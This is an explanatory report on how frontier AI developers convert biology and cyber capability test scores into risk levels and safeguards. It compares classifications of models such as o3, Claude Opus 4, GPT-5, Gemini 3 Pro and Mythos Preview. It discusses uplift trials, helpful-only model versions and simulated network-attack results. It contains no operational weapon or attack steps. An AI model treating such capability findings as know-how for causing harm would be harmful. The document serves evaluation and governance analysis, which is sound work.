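# How AI developers turn test results into risk levels, and why their judgements differ

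## How a test score becomes a risk level

Companies that build the most capable AI models test new models for abilities that could help someone do great harm. Each company then assigns the model a risk level, which determines how heavily it has to guard the model. Most of this testing covers biology and chemistry, cyber attacks, and automated AI research. A model might give a person with little training enough help to make a biological weapon, or it might automate attacks on computer systems that society depends on. It might also do AI research as well as a human expert, which could bring the other dangers sooner than anyone had planned for.

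These abilities emerge from training rather than from code that developers write, so developers have to test for them afterwards, preferably before the public gets access. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for how to report such tests, argues that good documentation helps governments avoid too much caution as well as too little. It adds that documentation matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because the developer often cannot undo the release.

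A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve. Publishing one was voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires it of large developers.

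A system card is the report a developer publishes with a single release or a small family of models. It gives the test results and the developer's own conclusions from them. Some developers call it a model card or a model report. A framework, by contrast, covers every model until the company revises it.

Outsiders know the process mainly from these documents, and four groups of reviewers have gone through them closely. AI Lab Watch was a site run by Zach Stein-Perlman alone, where he tracked what AI companies do about safety. His *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) examines the biology, cyber and AI-research tests that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had reported. In a notice on a copy of the site, Stein-Perlman writes that he no longer maintains it as of September 2025. Nine months later, Reletter's directory page *AI Lab Watch* still listed that month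 as the date of the newsletter's last issue.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, looked at the biology tests of eight developers and found that four had published nothing on the subject. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, compared three system cards from spring 2025 with a checklist of what such reports should disclose.

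SaferAI, a non-profit that works on risk management, graded the frameworks, not the reported tests. Its paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. A low grade means that a company has committed itself to little on paper, though its tests might still be good. All of these reviews date from 2025, and developers have since released stronger models and rewritten some of the policies.

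### From harm scenario to safeguards

A developer starts with a harm scenario and sets a capability threshold in words. It then chooses tests and test conditions, and runs the tests to get a score. If it has set an indicator threshold, it compares the score with that threshold. It then makes an overall judgement and assigns a risk level, along with the safeguards for that level.

In an invented example, two developers, Alder and Birch, have each trained a model that scores 60% on a test called Bench Repair. The test's 100 questions describe laboratory procedures that failed and ask what went wrong. Alder and Birch agree on the score, but they can still make different judgements at every step from the score to a risk level.

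Alder and Birch can disagree before anyone runs a test. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind AI evaluations, describes a process in which the developer first works out how a model could cause harm and then designs stand-in tasks. If Alder feared an amateur with a chatbot and Birch feared a well-funded team of experts, the Bench Repair results would be much less useful to Birch, since experts can fix their own procedures. Suppose instead that both fear the amateur.

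Each now needs a capability threshold, which describes in words the ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In biology the wording usually turns on uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Alder writes that the model must let an amateur finish the job. Birch writes that it must give an amateur significant help. Birch's model will cross its line much earlier, although both companies began from the same fear. (The real frameworks differ in wording too.)

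No test measures either threshold directly, because no company would have amateurs try to build a weapon. Developers may instead set the model exam-style questions, have experts probe it in conversation, or run an uplift trial, in which one group works with the model and a control group works without it. The mix varies between developers. By Ho and Berg's count, question sets with automatic marking made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

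People disagree about how much any of these substitutes can prove. The essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes some people who are alarmed that AI systems score in the top 1% of Biology Olympiad test-takers, and others who reply that such tests only measure recall of facts anyone could look up. Alder relies on Bench Repair alone, while Birch also runs an uplift trial, which turns out to be too small to give a conclusive result.

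The score also depends on the test conditions. One is elicitation, which means the tools, prompts, training and number of attempts that a tester uses to bring out a model's best performance. Another is the answer format. OpenAI's model o3 scored 59% on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory troubleshooting, when it had to pick one correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that it scored 44% when SecureBio, which made the test, later had it identify every correct answer. The easier format also hid a gap between o3 and its predecessor, o1, which scored 59% in that format too but only 35% in the harder one.

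The number of attempts can matter even more. Stein-Perlman points out that Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, then got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts. He thinks allowing several attempts is the better measure, because in real use people can often try again or pick the best of several outputs. That seems right for a program that either runs or crashes, but less so for advice whose errors an amateur could not spot.

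Suppose Alder's 60% comes from giving its model one attempt at each question, while Birch's comes from giving its model ten and counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent and the questions equally hard, a model with a 9% chance of success on each attempt has a chance of 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%, of solving a question within ten. Birch's model could therefore match Alder's score even though it fails about 91% of its attempts and Alder's fails only 40%. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that proper elicitation and consistent testing across models help make an assessment valid.

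With only 100 questions, a score of 60% has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, because it depends partly on which questions the test happens to include. The score also means little without a human baseline, which is how well people, usually experts, do on the same test. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on Virology Capabilities Test questions from their own specialities, a figure that Ho and Berg cite to show how hard the test is. A score of 60% would be impressive on that test but mediocre on one where experts get 90%.

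Some tests also become saturated, which means that models score so high that their scores no longer differ meaningfully. Reed and colleagues suspect that this explains the tie between o3 and o1.

An indicator threshold, which Stelling and colleagues call a key risk indicator threshold, is a test result that the developer names in advance as evidence that a model has, or has not, reached the capability threshold. It can be a rule-in criterion, where a score above it shows that the model has the dangerous ability, or a rule-out criterion, where the developer concludes from a score below it that the model lacks the ability.

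Alder has set a rule-in threshold of 80%, and Birch has set a rule-out threshold of 50%. Both models score 60%, so Alder's test has not shown that the ability is present, and Birch's has not shown that it is absent. These findings are compatible, and both leave open whether the model has the ability. However, Alder's result is easily misread as reassuring and Birch's as alarming. A developer with no indicator threshold would have even more room to interpret a score of 60%.

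Somebody therefore has to make an overall judgement from all the evidence, and the test scores may not be the main basis for it. Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

When the evidence is inconclusive, the result depends on which mistake the developer would rather risk. Alder assigns its model the lower risk level because nobody has shown the model to be dangerous. Birch has not shown that its model has the dangerous ability either, but it assigns the higher level because it cannot rule the ability out. This is called a precautionary classification. On the assumptions above, Alder's model is probably the stronger of the two, even though it has the lower risk level.

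The risk level matters because it determines which safeguards the company applies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post of February 2026, describes this as an if-then commitment, in which the company adopts stricter protections if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* explains that the protections for biology must stop dangerous people from misusing the model through the company's own service, and from stealing the weights and running the model themselves.

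Alder and Birch can also attach different protections to a level, even if they describe it in similar words. And a company can later change what it said it would do at a given level. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that an expert panel convened by the Future of Life Institute believes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds.

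An outsider who reads only "60%, lower risk level" cannot tell which of these choices produced the verdict. To make its judgement auditable, Alder would have to report enough for someone with the same evidence to check whether the classification follows. It would need to publish at least the threshold, the test conditions, the human baseline and the cut-off, and explain how it weighed conflicting evidence.

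### What the levels are called

Each developer has its own names for the levels, and Anthropic has renamed some of its levels. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and CB for chemical and biological weapons only. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries follow the versions that METR compared in December 2025.

| Developer | Names | What they name |
|---|---|---|
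| Anthropic, older policy | CBRN-3, CBRN-4, AI R&D-4 | Abilities |
| Anthropic, older policy | ASL-2, ASL-3 | Sets of safeguards |
| Anthropic, 2026 policy | CB-1, CB-2 | Abilities |
| OpenAI | High, Critical | Abilities, defined separately for each field |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), such as CBRN uplift level 1 | Abilities |

OpenAI's two levels, High and Critical, differ in when a model needs safeguards. A model at High needs misuse safeguards before release, and suitable security during development. A model at Critical needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Some older OpenAI verdicts also use "medium", the level the company gave its o1-preview model for biology.

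The name ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3, causes the most confusion because it sounds like a grade for the model, and people do use it that way. In Anthropic's older policy, ASL-3 named the protections required for a model with the ability called CBRN-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025) describes these protections as a security standard that makes the weights harder to steal and a deployment standard against misuse for weapons. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds that ASL-2 protections sufficed, or if it had passed a threshold and the ASL-3 protections were in place. The guide *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) correctly describes the model Claude Opus 4.1 as requiring ASL-3 safeguards.

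In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could help an amateur build a weapon. "ASL-3" therefore refers to the protections Anthropic applied and does not mean the model was shown to have this ability.

CB-1 and CB-2 don't have this ambiguity, because each names an ability. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, CB-1 concerns helping people with basic technical training produce weapons that already exist, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic reworded the CB-2 threshold in version 3.3 of its policy, in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the company regards the change as a clarification. Comparing two CB-2 verdicts still requires checking which wording applied to each.

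Comparing "ASL-3" with OpenAI's "High" therefore means comparing a set of protections with an ability. In biology, the closer counterpart to High is CB-1, because both concern people with modest training and weapons that already exist.

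## Similar models placed at different risk levels, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and judged it below High in biology. Five weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Both companies thought their model was close to being able to help someone with little training make a biological weapon. OpenAI took this as a reason to invest in safeguards for its next models, whereas Anthropic applied its stricter protections straight away.

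The different risk levels would show that the two companies disagree about how much risk to accept only if their models were about equally capable. Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether they were.

### What makes two models similar

The best evidence comes from outside testers who give each model the same test. SecureBio did this in summer 2025 with o3, OpenAI's newer GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, and OpenAI published the results in GPT-5's system card. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 scored 42.0% and GPT-5 scored 41.4%, while human experts averaged 22.6%. SecureBio gave Grok 4 only the questions without images, on which it scored 45.8% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%.

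On this evidence, the three models were about equally good at troubleshooting virology experiments. The table doesn't include Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it can't be used to compare the three models with them. It also covers only one kind of task, and two models could be equally good at answering questions while one is much better at carrying out a long project.

Scores also depend on which version of a model is tested. SecureBio also tested helpful-only versions, from which the developer has removed the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. These would be expected to score at least as well as the ordinary versions, but on a set of questions about human pathogens they scored lower. GPT-5 scored 53.7% and its helpful-only version 42.9%, while o3 scored 58.3% and its helpful-only version 46.0%. A reviewer who compared one company's helpful-only model with another's ordinary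 model could therefore find a ten-point gap between two equally capable models.

A composite index, such as Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, avoids the problem of missing models by combining results from many tests into one score. However, Epoch's index measures general ability, which may not match a model's ability in one dangerous field. For example, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, did noticeably better than the full version at simulated network attacks, though an index of general ability would presumably rank it lower.

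Developers' own claims are the weakest evidence that two models are similar. A developer chooses the version and the test conditions, and often compares the result only with its own earlier models. Even results from a shared test may not be comparable. Reed and colleagues found a variant of the Virology Capabilities Test in all three of the reports they examined, on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind had used the easier answer format and Anthropic the harder one. OpenAI compared o3 with a human average of 40%, Anthropic used the much lower human average from the harder format, and Google DeepMind gave no human score.

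Ho and Berg had the same problem in June 2025 with o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI had released alongside o3. They thought it was broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, but could not tell how it would do in Anthropic's uplift trial. They wrote that, apart from saturated public tests, people rarely learn how one company's model does on another company's test.

Two models are similar enough to compare their risk levels if the same tester ran the same test of the relevant ability on comparable versions of both, and the difference between their scores is small compared with the measurement error. The test also has to be hard enough that neither model scores near the maximum, because otherwise equal scores are weak evidence of similarity. An index or a developer's claim can make similarity plausible but can't establish it. If two similar models get different risk levels, their developers disagree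 only if the levels mean roughly the same thing.

### Biology in spring 2025

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests of o3 and o4-mini and judged both models to be below the High risk level in all three fields the company tracks. In the biology tests, the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI considered this risk limited because such experts already know a great deal. The High level in biology concerns help to novices, and OpenAI wrote that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of giving them meaningful help.

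On multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that people rarely write down, o3 scored above 63%, the threshold for the top fifth of PhD experts, but below the experts' consensus score of 80%. When the models had to explain how to fix faulty laboratory protocols, only one version of o3, with web browsing and no refusals, beat the median expert's 42%, and no version reached the consensus score of 54%.

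OpenAI executives said in June that they expected forthcoming models to reach High, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

Anthropic had more evidence. Ho and Berg counted ten biology evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and four for o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic's most direct evaluation was an uplift trial, which gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consultancy, marked the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%.

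That is an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Anthropic had worked out beforehand that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, so both models passed. It nevertheless judged Opus 4 too close to that limit to rule the ability out.

This caution seems right given how small the groups were. Anthropic gives a range of 13 points either side of the average for both the control group and the Opus 4 group. If these ranges describe the uncertainty in the averages, the true uplift could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3 times.

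Anthropic also set the models two long virology tasks, on which a score below 50% would rule the ability out and a score above 80% would rule it in. With five attempts allowed, Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%, passing the upper threshold on one task. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, and Anthropic's own rule required further evaluation for scores between the two thresholds. The other evidence mostly supported a lower risk level for Sonnet 4, since Deloitte's experts found it about as capable as its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and clearly less capable than Opus 4.

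Anthropic released Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. These decisions are consistent, because Anthropic gave both models the same tests under the same policy and their scores differed. However, participants in the uplift trial used an early snapshot of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released model, so the trial may exaggerate the gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

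In June, Google DeepMind placed Gemini 2.5 Pro below CBRN uplift level 1, which concerns help for people with few resources. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the model gave accurate and detailed answers, and made it somewhat easier to piece together procedures than a web search would. But it did "not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages".

The model also did better than earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice test in the report. Reed and colleagues redrew Google DeepMind's chart of six results with expert scores added. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the tests and may have equalled them on the other three. (The virology comparison flatters the model, because the experts' score came from the harder format.)

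Google DeepMind and Anthropic described Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4 in very similar terms. Both models helped with some steps and failed at others. Anthropic's outside experts found that Opus 4 gave better answers on some topics but still did poorly in other key parts of the process, and everyone who took part in the uplift trial made critical errors. Google DeepMind concluded that its model had not reached the level, while Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had, and both conclusions could be true of the same model.

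o3 and Claude Opus 4 come closest to showing a real disagreement between companies. The abilities behind High and ASL-3 are near counterparts, and each company thought that its model was near the line. They differed over what to do about a near miss. Ho and Berg sided with Anthropic, in that they too thought nobody could rule out the ability in Opus 4. If o4-mini was as capable as they believed, the same doubt applied to OpenAI's models.

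The weakest part of the comparison is the assumption that o3 and Opus 4 were similarly capable in biology. Neither company's report contains a biology test that both models took in the same form, and Ho and Berg's remark about o4-mini is about general ability. The practical difference was also smaller than the labels suggest, because OpenAI put safeguards on o3 in biology and its other risk areas. However, o3's level did not trigger the formal safeguards report that OpenAI's policy requires for models rated High.

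### GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and treated it as High in biology. It wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that the model remained on the cusp of being able to. Four months earlier, OpenAI had described o3 in almost the same words but had not treated it as High.

The scores had barely changed either. Besides the question sets, SecureBio gave GPT-5 and o3 longer tasks. GPT-5's helpful-only version did slightly worse than o3's on two of these, slightly better on one and nearly the same on another. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 beat o3 by one percentage point at spotting errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, but o3 still had the top score on the multiple-choice questions about practical know-how.

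OpenAI raised the level mainly to make sure it would be ready for future updates to GPT-5, which might be more capable. Its tests at the time showed hardly any change in ability. SecureBio's staff also probed both models by hand and found them broadly similar, which makes it less likely that the tests missed a real improvement.

OpenAI placed GPT-5 at High and o3 below High, which is the best documented case of similar models being placed at different levels. OpenAI is entitled to prepare early and stated its reason plainly, so this isn't a disagreement. But the levels don't show which of the two models is more dangerous.

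Grok 4 scored close to GPT-5 on three of the four question sets used to test both models, and clearly lower on the fourth. xAI has also said that its most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities, so it and OpenAI seem to have agreed in this case.

Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and placed it below CBRN uplift level 1. This gave it a lower biology risk level than GPT-5, although it scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (153.4 against 150.0). The index doesn't measure biology, and a lead of 3.4 points on general tests is poor evidence about how far an amateur would get in a laboratory with the model's help.

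Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) records better scores than before on LAB-Bench, a set of laboratory biology tests, but no statistically significant change on the Virology Capabilities Test. Experts who questioned the model at length found that it mostly saved time. Its answers were generally accurate, but they rarely went beyond what was already on the web and lacked the detail that a person with modest resources would need. Outside testers also thought that it might save time for technically trained people, but that it was of little use, and sometimes a hindrance, to people with less training.

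Google DeepMind also considered the first results of a trial that Panoplia Laboratories ran with novices in a real laboratory. The trial compared novices who could use AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet. Gemini 2.5 Pro is older than Gemini 3 Pro, the model under review, so the results are only indirect evidence about the newer model. Still, Google DeepMind made a fuller case for Gemini 3 Pro than it had for Gemini 2.5 Pro in June.

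Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds as early warnings that a model may reach a risk level before the company's next full assessment. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold for biology. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached it, and Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that Deep Think had reached the risk level itself. The company later concluded that it had not.

This is puzzling because Gemini 3 Pro matched or beat Deep Think, the previous best model, on these tests. The likely explanation is that Google DeepMind changed the threshold between the two verdicts, when it published version 3.0 of its framework on 22 September 2025. The new version ties the biology level more closely to the harm a model would add in the real world, which the company believes makes it better calibrated. That may well be true, but because the threshold changed, the missing alert doesn't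 show that Gemini 3 Pro was less capable in biology than Deep Think.

Google DeepMind kept safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro in this field anyway, as a precaution. So the two companies did much the same thing, although they classified their models differently. Both applied biology safeguards, and neither claimed to have shown that its model could do what the level describes. But OpenAI's safeguards follow from the level it assigned, whereas Google DeepMind could relax its safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro without changing any classification.

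The different risk levels are weak evidence that the developers disagree about the models, because the levels have different definitions and only a general index covers both models.

### Cyber levels in 2026

In 2025, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's judgements of cyber risk were easy to reconcile. OpenAI placed GPT-5 below its High level for cyber risk. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro below its own cyber level, although both reached the alert threshold for it. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of the 12 hardest problems in one of its benchmarks, and that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. But Gemini 3 Pro solved none of 13 newer challenges from start to finish, and Google DeepMind did not change its verdict.

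The models of 2026 were much stronger, and outsiders had a better way to compare them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had built a practice network, or range, called The Last Ones. UK AISI describes it as a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It built the range because shorter exercises test one skill at a time, while real attacks require chaining dozens of steps together.

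UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports May 2026 results in which a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. In an earlier round, GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

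If both models had a 45% chance of finishing each attempt, their totals over ten attempts each would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The range results therefore suggest that Mythos Preview was ahead but are far from proving it.

On the institute's shorter exercises, by contrast, GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview. Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, Mythos Preview 68.6%, and the next model, GPT-5.4, 52.4%. In UK AISI's first evaluation of Mythos Preview, the model had scored 73% on expert-level tasks. The tasks or the runs may have changed between evaluations, but the 4.4-point difference between Mythos Preview's two scores is larger than the 2.8-point gap between it and GPT-5.5.

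People were also comparing different versions of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that some testers had used an earlier version, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. The April version was much better at developing exploits, or ways to take advantage of software flaws. Many of the tests that people first used to compare it with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, so they barely showed the difference. The difference appeared in Epoch AI's separate cyber index once newer, harder tests were available.

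So GPT-5.5 was similar to the earlier version of Mythos Preview, and the April version was probably stronger. Either way, both models were at the top of the field that spring. UK AISI had estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models performed well above that trend.

The Decoder points out that the institute's simulations had no active defenders or security monitoring, and that models were not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real network. The results are therefore more informative about poorly protected networks and do not measure success against a well-defended company.

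The two leading models were given the same test, but we can't compare their developers' official cyber ratings because Anthropic had no cyber level to assign. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of Anthropic's policy described the kind of cyber ability that might pose serious risks but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category. Anthropic still tests its models for cyber ability, but its policy doesn't commit it to apply safeguards at any particular result.

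OpenAI's policy did have cyber levels. GPT-5.5 must have been at High or below, because OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its later model GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach Critical. The other model completed more attempts on the range than GPT-5.5 but had no cyber level.

The companies differ here because Anthropic's policy has no risk level for cyber ability. They don't disagree about what the models can do, and they aren't using different names for the same level. Anthropic may still have restricted Mythos Preview carefully, since a company can restrict a model without assigning it a level. But without a written rule for cyber ability, outsiders can't check whether the company's decisions followed its own policy.

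Google DeepMind's policy falls in between, with a single cyber level. Anterola and colleagues think that level describes roughly the same harm as OpenAI's High. However, Google DeepMind's level depends on how much harm a model would add, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High but not Google DeepMind's level, even if both companies applied their policies correctly.

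They also found no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level at either Anthropic or Google DeepMind. (Their comparison uses version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, although Google DeepMind had published version 3.1 in April 2026.) GPT-6 Astra's position as the only model at Critical is therefore weak evidence that it is the most dangerous one, because an Anthropic model could be just as capable at cyber attack and not receive an equivalent rating.

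### The upper biology level

The biology cases so far concern help for amateurs. Some policies have a higher level for help to people with expertise or resources, but in 2025 the developers said they were confident that their models fell short of it.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 for the ability to give substantial help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources. It called this threat model ASL-4, described its work on it as preliminary, and concluded that both models were well below the threshold. One reason it gave was that the new models were not much better than Claude Sonnet 3.7. An outside expert who questioned Opus 4 for two days found some uplift in at least one place, but no overall improvement over Sonnet 3.7. On a set of unusual biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, Sonnet 3.7 0.41 and Sonnet 4 0.37.

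Anthropic was right to treat those scores as only weak evidence. SecureBio, which wrote the questions, had no human baseline yet, but its researchers expected experts to score about 10%, and all three models scored far above that. Anthropic also noted that comparing each model with the one before can hide the fact that a model has crossed an important threshold, if every step is small. Any argument from similarity can also repeat an earlier mistake, since a new model judged similar to a misclassified one would be misclassified too.

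OpenAI placed GPT-5 at High rather than Critical, so both OpenAI and Anthropic judged their own models to be below the top level. In its reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind gave a verdict only on CBRN uplift level 1, which can't be compared with OpenAI's or Anthropic's verdict. Anthropic has since moved to CB-2, so in its later verdicts at this level it answers a somewhat different question than it did for Opus 4.

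### The classifications side by side

The table gives the date of each model's release or its developer's report, except for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, where it gives the date of the range results. VCT stands for the Virology Capabilities Test, and the VCT figures for o3 and GPT-5 are SecureBio's. The uplift figures come from Anthropic's own trial, so readers can use them to compare its two models with each other but not with other developers' models.

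| Model and field | Date | Shared measure | Declared level | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, biology | April 2025 | VCT: 42.0% | Below High | On the cusp of helping novices, but not there yet |
| Claude Opus 4, biology | May 2025 | Uplift: 2.53 times | ASL-3 protections, as a precaution | Anthropic could not rule out the ability |
| Claude Sonnet 4, biology | May 2025 | Uplift: 1.70 times | ASL-2 protections | Below the thresholds of concern |
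| Gemini 2.5 Pro, biology | June 2025 | None in the same form | Below CBRN uplift level 1 | Does not consistently get people through the key bottlenecks |
| GPT-5, biology | August 2025 | VCT: 41.4%; Epoch index: 150.0 | High, as a precaution | Readiness for future updates |
| Gemini 3 Pro, biology | November 2025 | Epoch index: 153.4 | Below CBRN uplift level 1; alert not reached | Answers lack the novelty and detail to help much |
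| Claude Mythos Preview, cyber | May 2026 | UK AISI range: 6 of 10 | None | Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold |
| GPT-5.5, cyber | May 2026 | UK AISI range: 3 of 10 | No higher than High | Inferred from OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at Critical |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyber | September 2026 | None used here | Critical | OpenAI judged that it had crossed the threshold |

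## What the written thresholds say and where they differ

These classifications differ partly because of how the thresholds are worded. A threshold on misuse can have four parts: who gets help from the model, the baseline for judging that help, what the person could then do, and how much harm could follow. Most of the published thresholds leave at least one of these unspecified.

The texts also differ in age. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025, the day before the company released o3, and OpenAI was still applying its Critical cyber level in August 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, from April 2026. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July, when version 3.4 took effect.

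The table splits the biology and cyber thresholds into their parts. Google DeepMind's cyber wording comes from version 3.0 (September 2025), as Anterola and colleagues quote it. OpenAI lists the harms separately from the thresholds, as things that could happen once a model has the ability.

| Threshold | Who gets help | Compared with | To do what | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Create known biological or chemical threats | More frequent attacks by non-state groups |
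| Anthropic CB-1 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Not stated | Make or obtain weapons, and use them | "Catastrophic damages" |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift level 1 | People with limited resources | The world without the model (implied) | Prepare or carry out an attack | Harm the model would add |
| OpenAI Critical, biology | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Not stated | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or have the model do all the work | Possibly millions of deaths |
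| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-funded team | The best AI models of 2023 | Develop and use new weapons without a world-leading specialist | At least comparable to COVID-19 |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Not stated | Not stated | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them | More and larger attacks |
| Google DeepMind cyber level | Not stated | The world without generative AI | High-impact attacks | Added harm "at severe scale" |
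| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Nobody, as the model works alone | Not stated | Break into many well-defended critical systems, or devise new kinds of attack | Catastrophe caused by a single actor |

### Biology

OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 thresholds are similar, but OpenAI's wording covers creating a weapon, while Anthropic's also covers using it. A model that could guide a student through creating a weapon but couldn't help with using it would meet OpenAI's threshold but arguably not Anthropic's.

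For a model to reach the threshold, OpenAI requires its help to be "meaningful", and Anthropic requires it to help "significantly". Neither threshold specifies how much help that is. The limit of 2.8 times that Anthropic set for Claude Opus 4 isn't in its current policy, so the company could use a different limit for its next model without revising the policy.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before chatbots were in common use. Suppose that a novice with the 2021 tools has a 10% chance of completing some task, and that each new model adds five percentage points. A company that regards a doubling as meaningful would cross its threshold at the second model if it compared with 2021, but would never cross it if it compared each model with the one before,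 because the largest relative increase, from 10% to 15%, is only 1.5 times.

A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but a model can then count as High even if it is no more helpful than one anybody can download. The comparison is also hard to reproduce, since testers in 2026 can't easily restrict a control group to the internet as it was in 2021.

Anthropic uses a different baseline date for CB-2, comparing the model with the best AI models of 2023. Those include GPT-4, so help that GPT-4 could give would count under OpenAI's baseline but not under Anthropic's.

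Anthropic considerably reworded its CB-2 threshold in May 2026. Under the February version, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Under the current version, the model must substitute for scarce human expertise, so that a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes could use it to do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The damage now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse.

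So Anthropic raised the level of ability needed to cross the threshold and lowered the level of harm. A model that saved an expert team a year's work but could not replace the missing specialist might have crossed the February threshold but would not cross the current one. A model that replaced the specialist, but only for weapons about as harmful as COVID-19, would cross only the current one. The revision therefore changes which models cross the threshold, as well as making the text more specific. Anthropic says the revision better tracks the threat it is concerned about.

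A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in biology in two ways, and only the first resembles CB-2. The second is to complete the whole process of creating a biological threat, even a known one, without human intervention when connected to suitable equipment.

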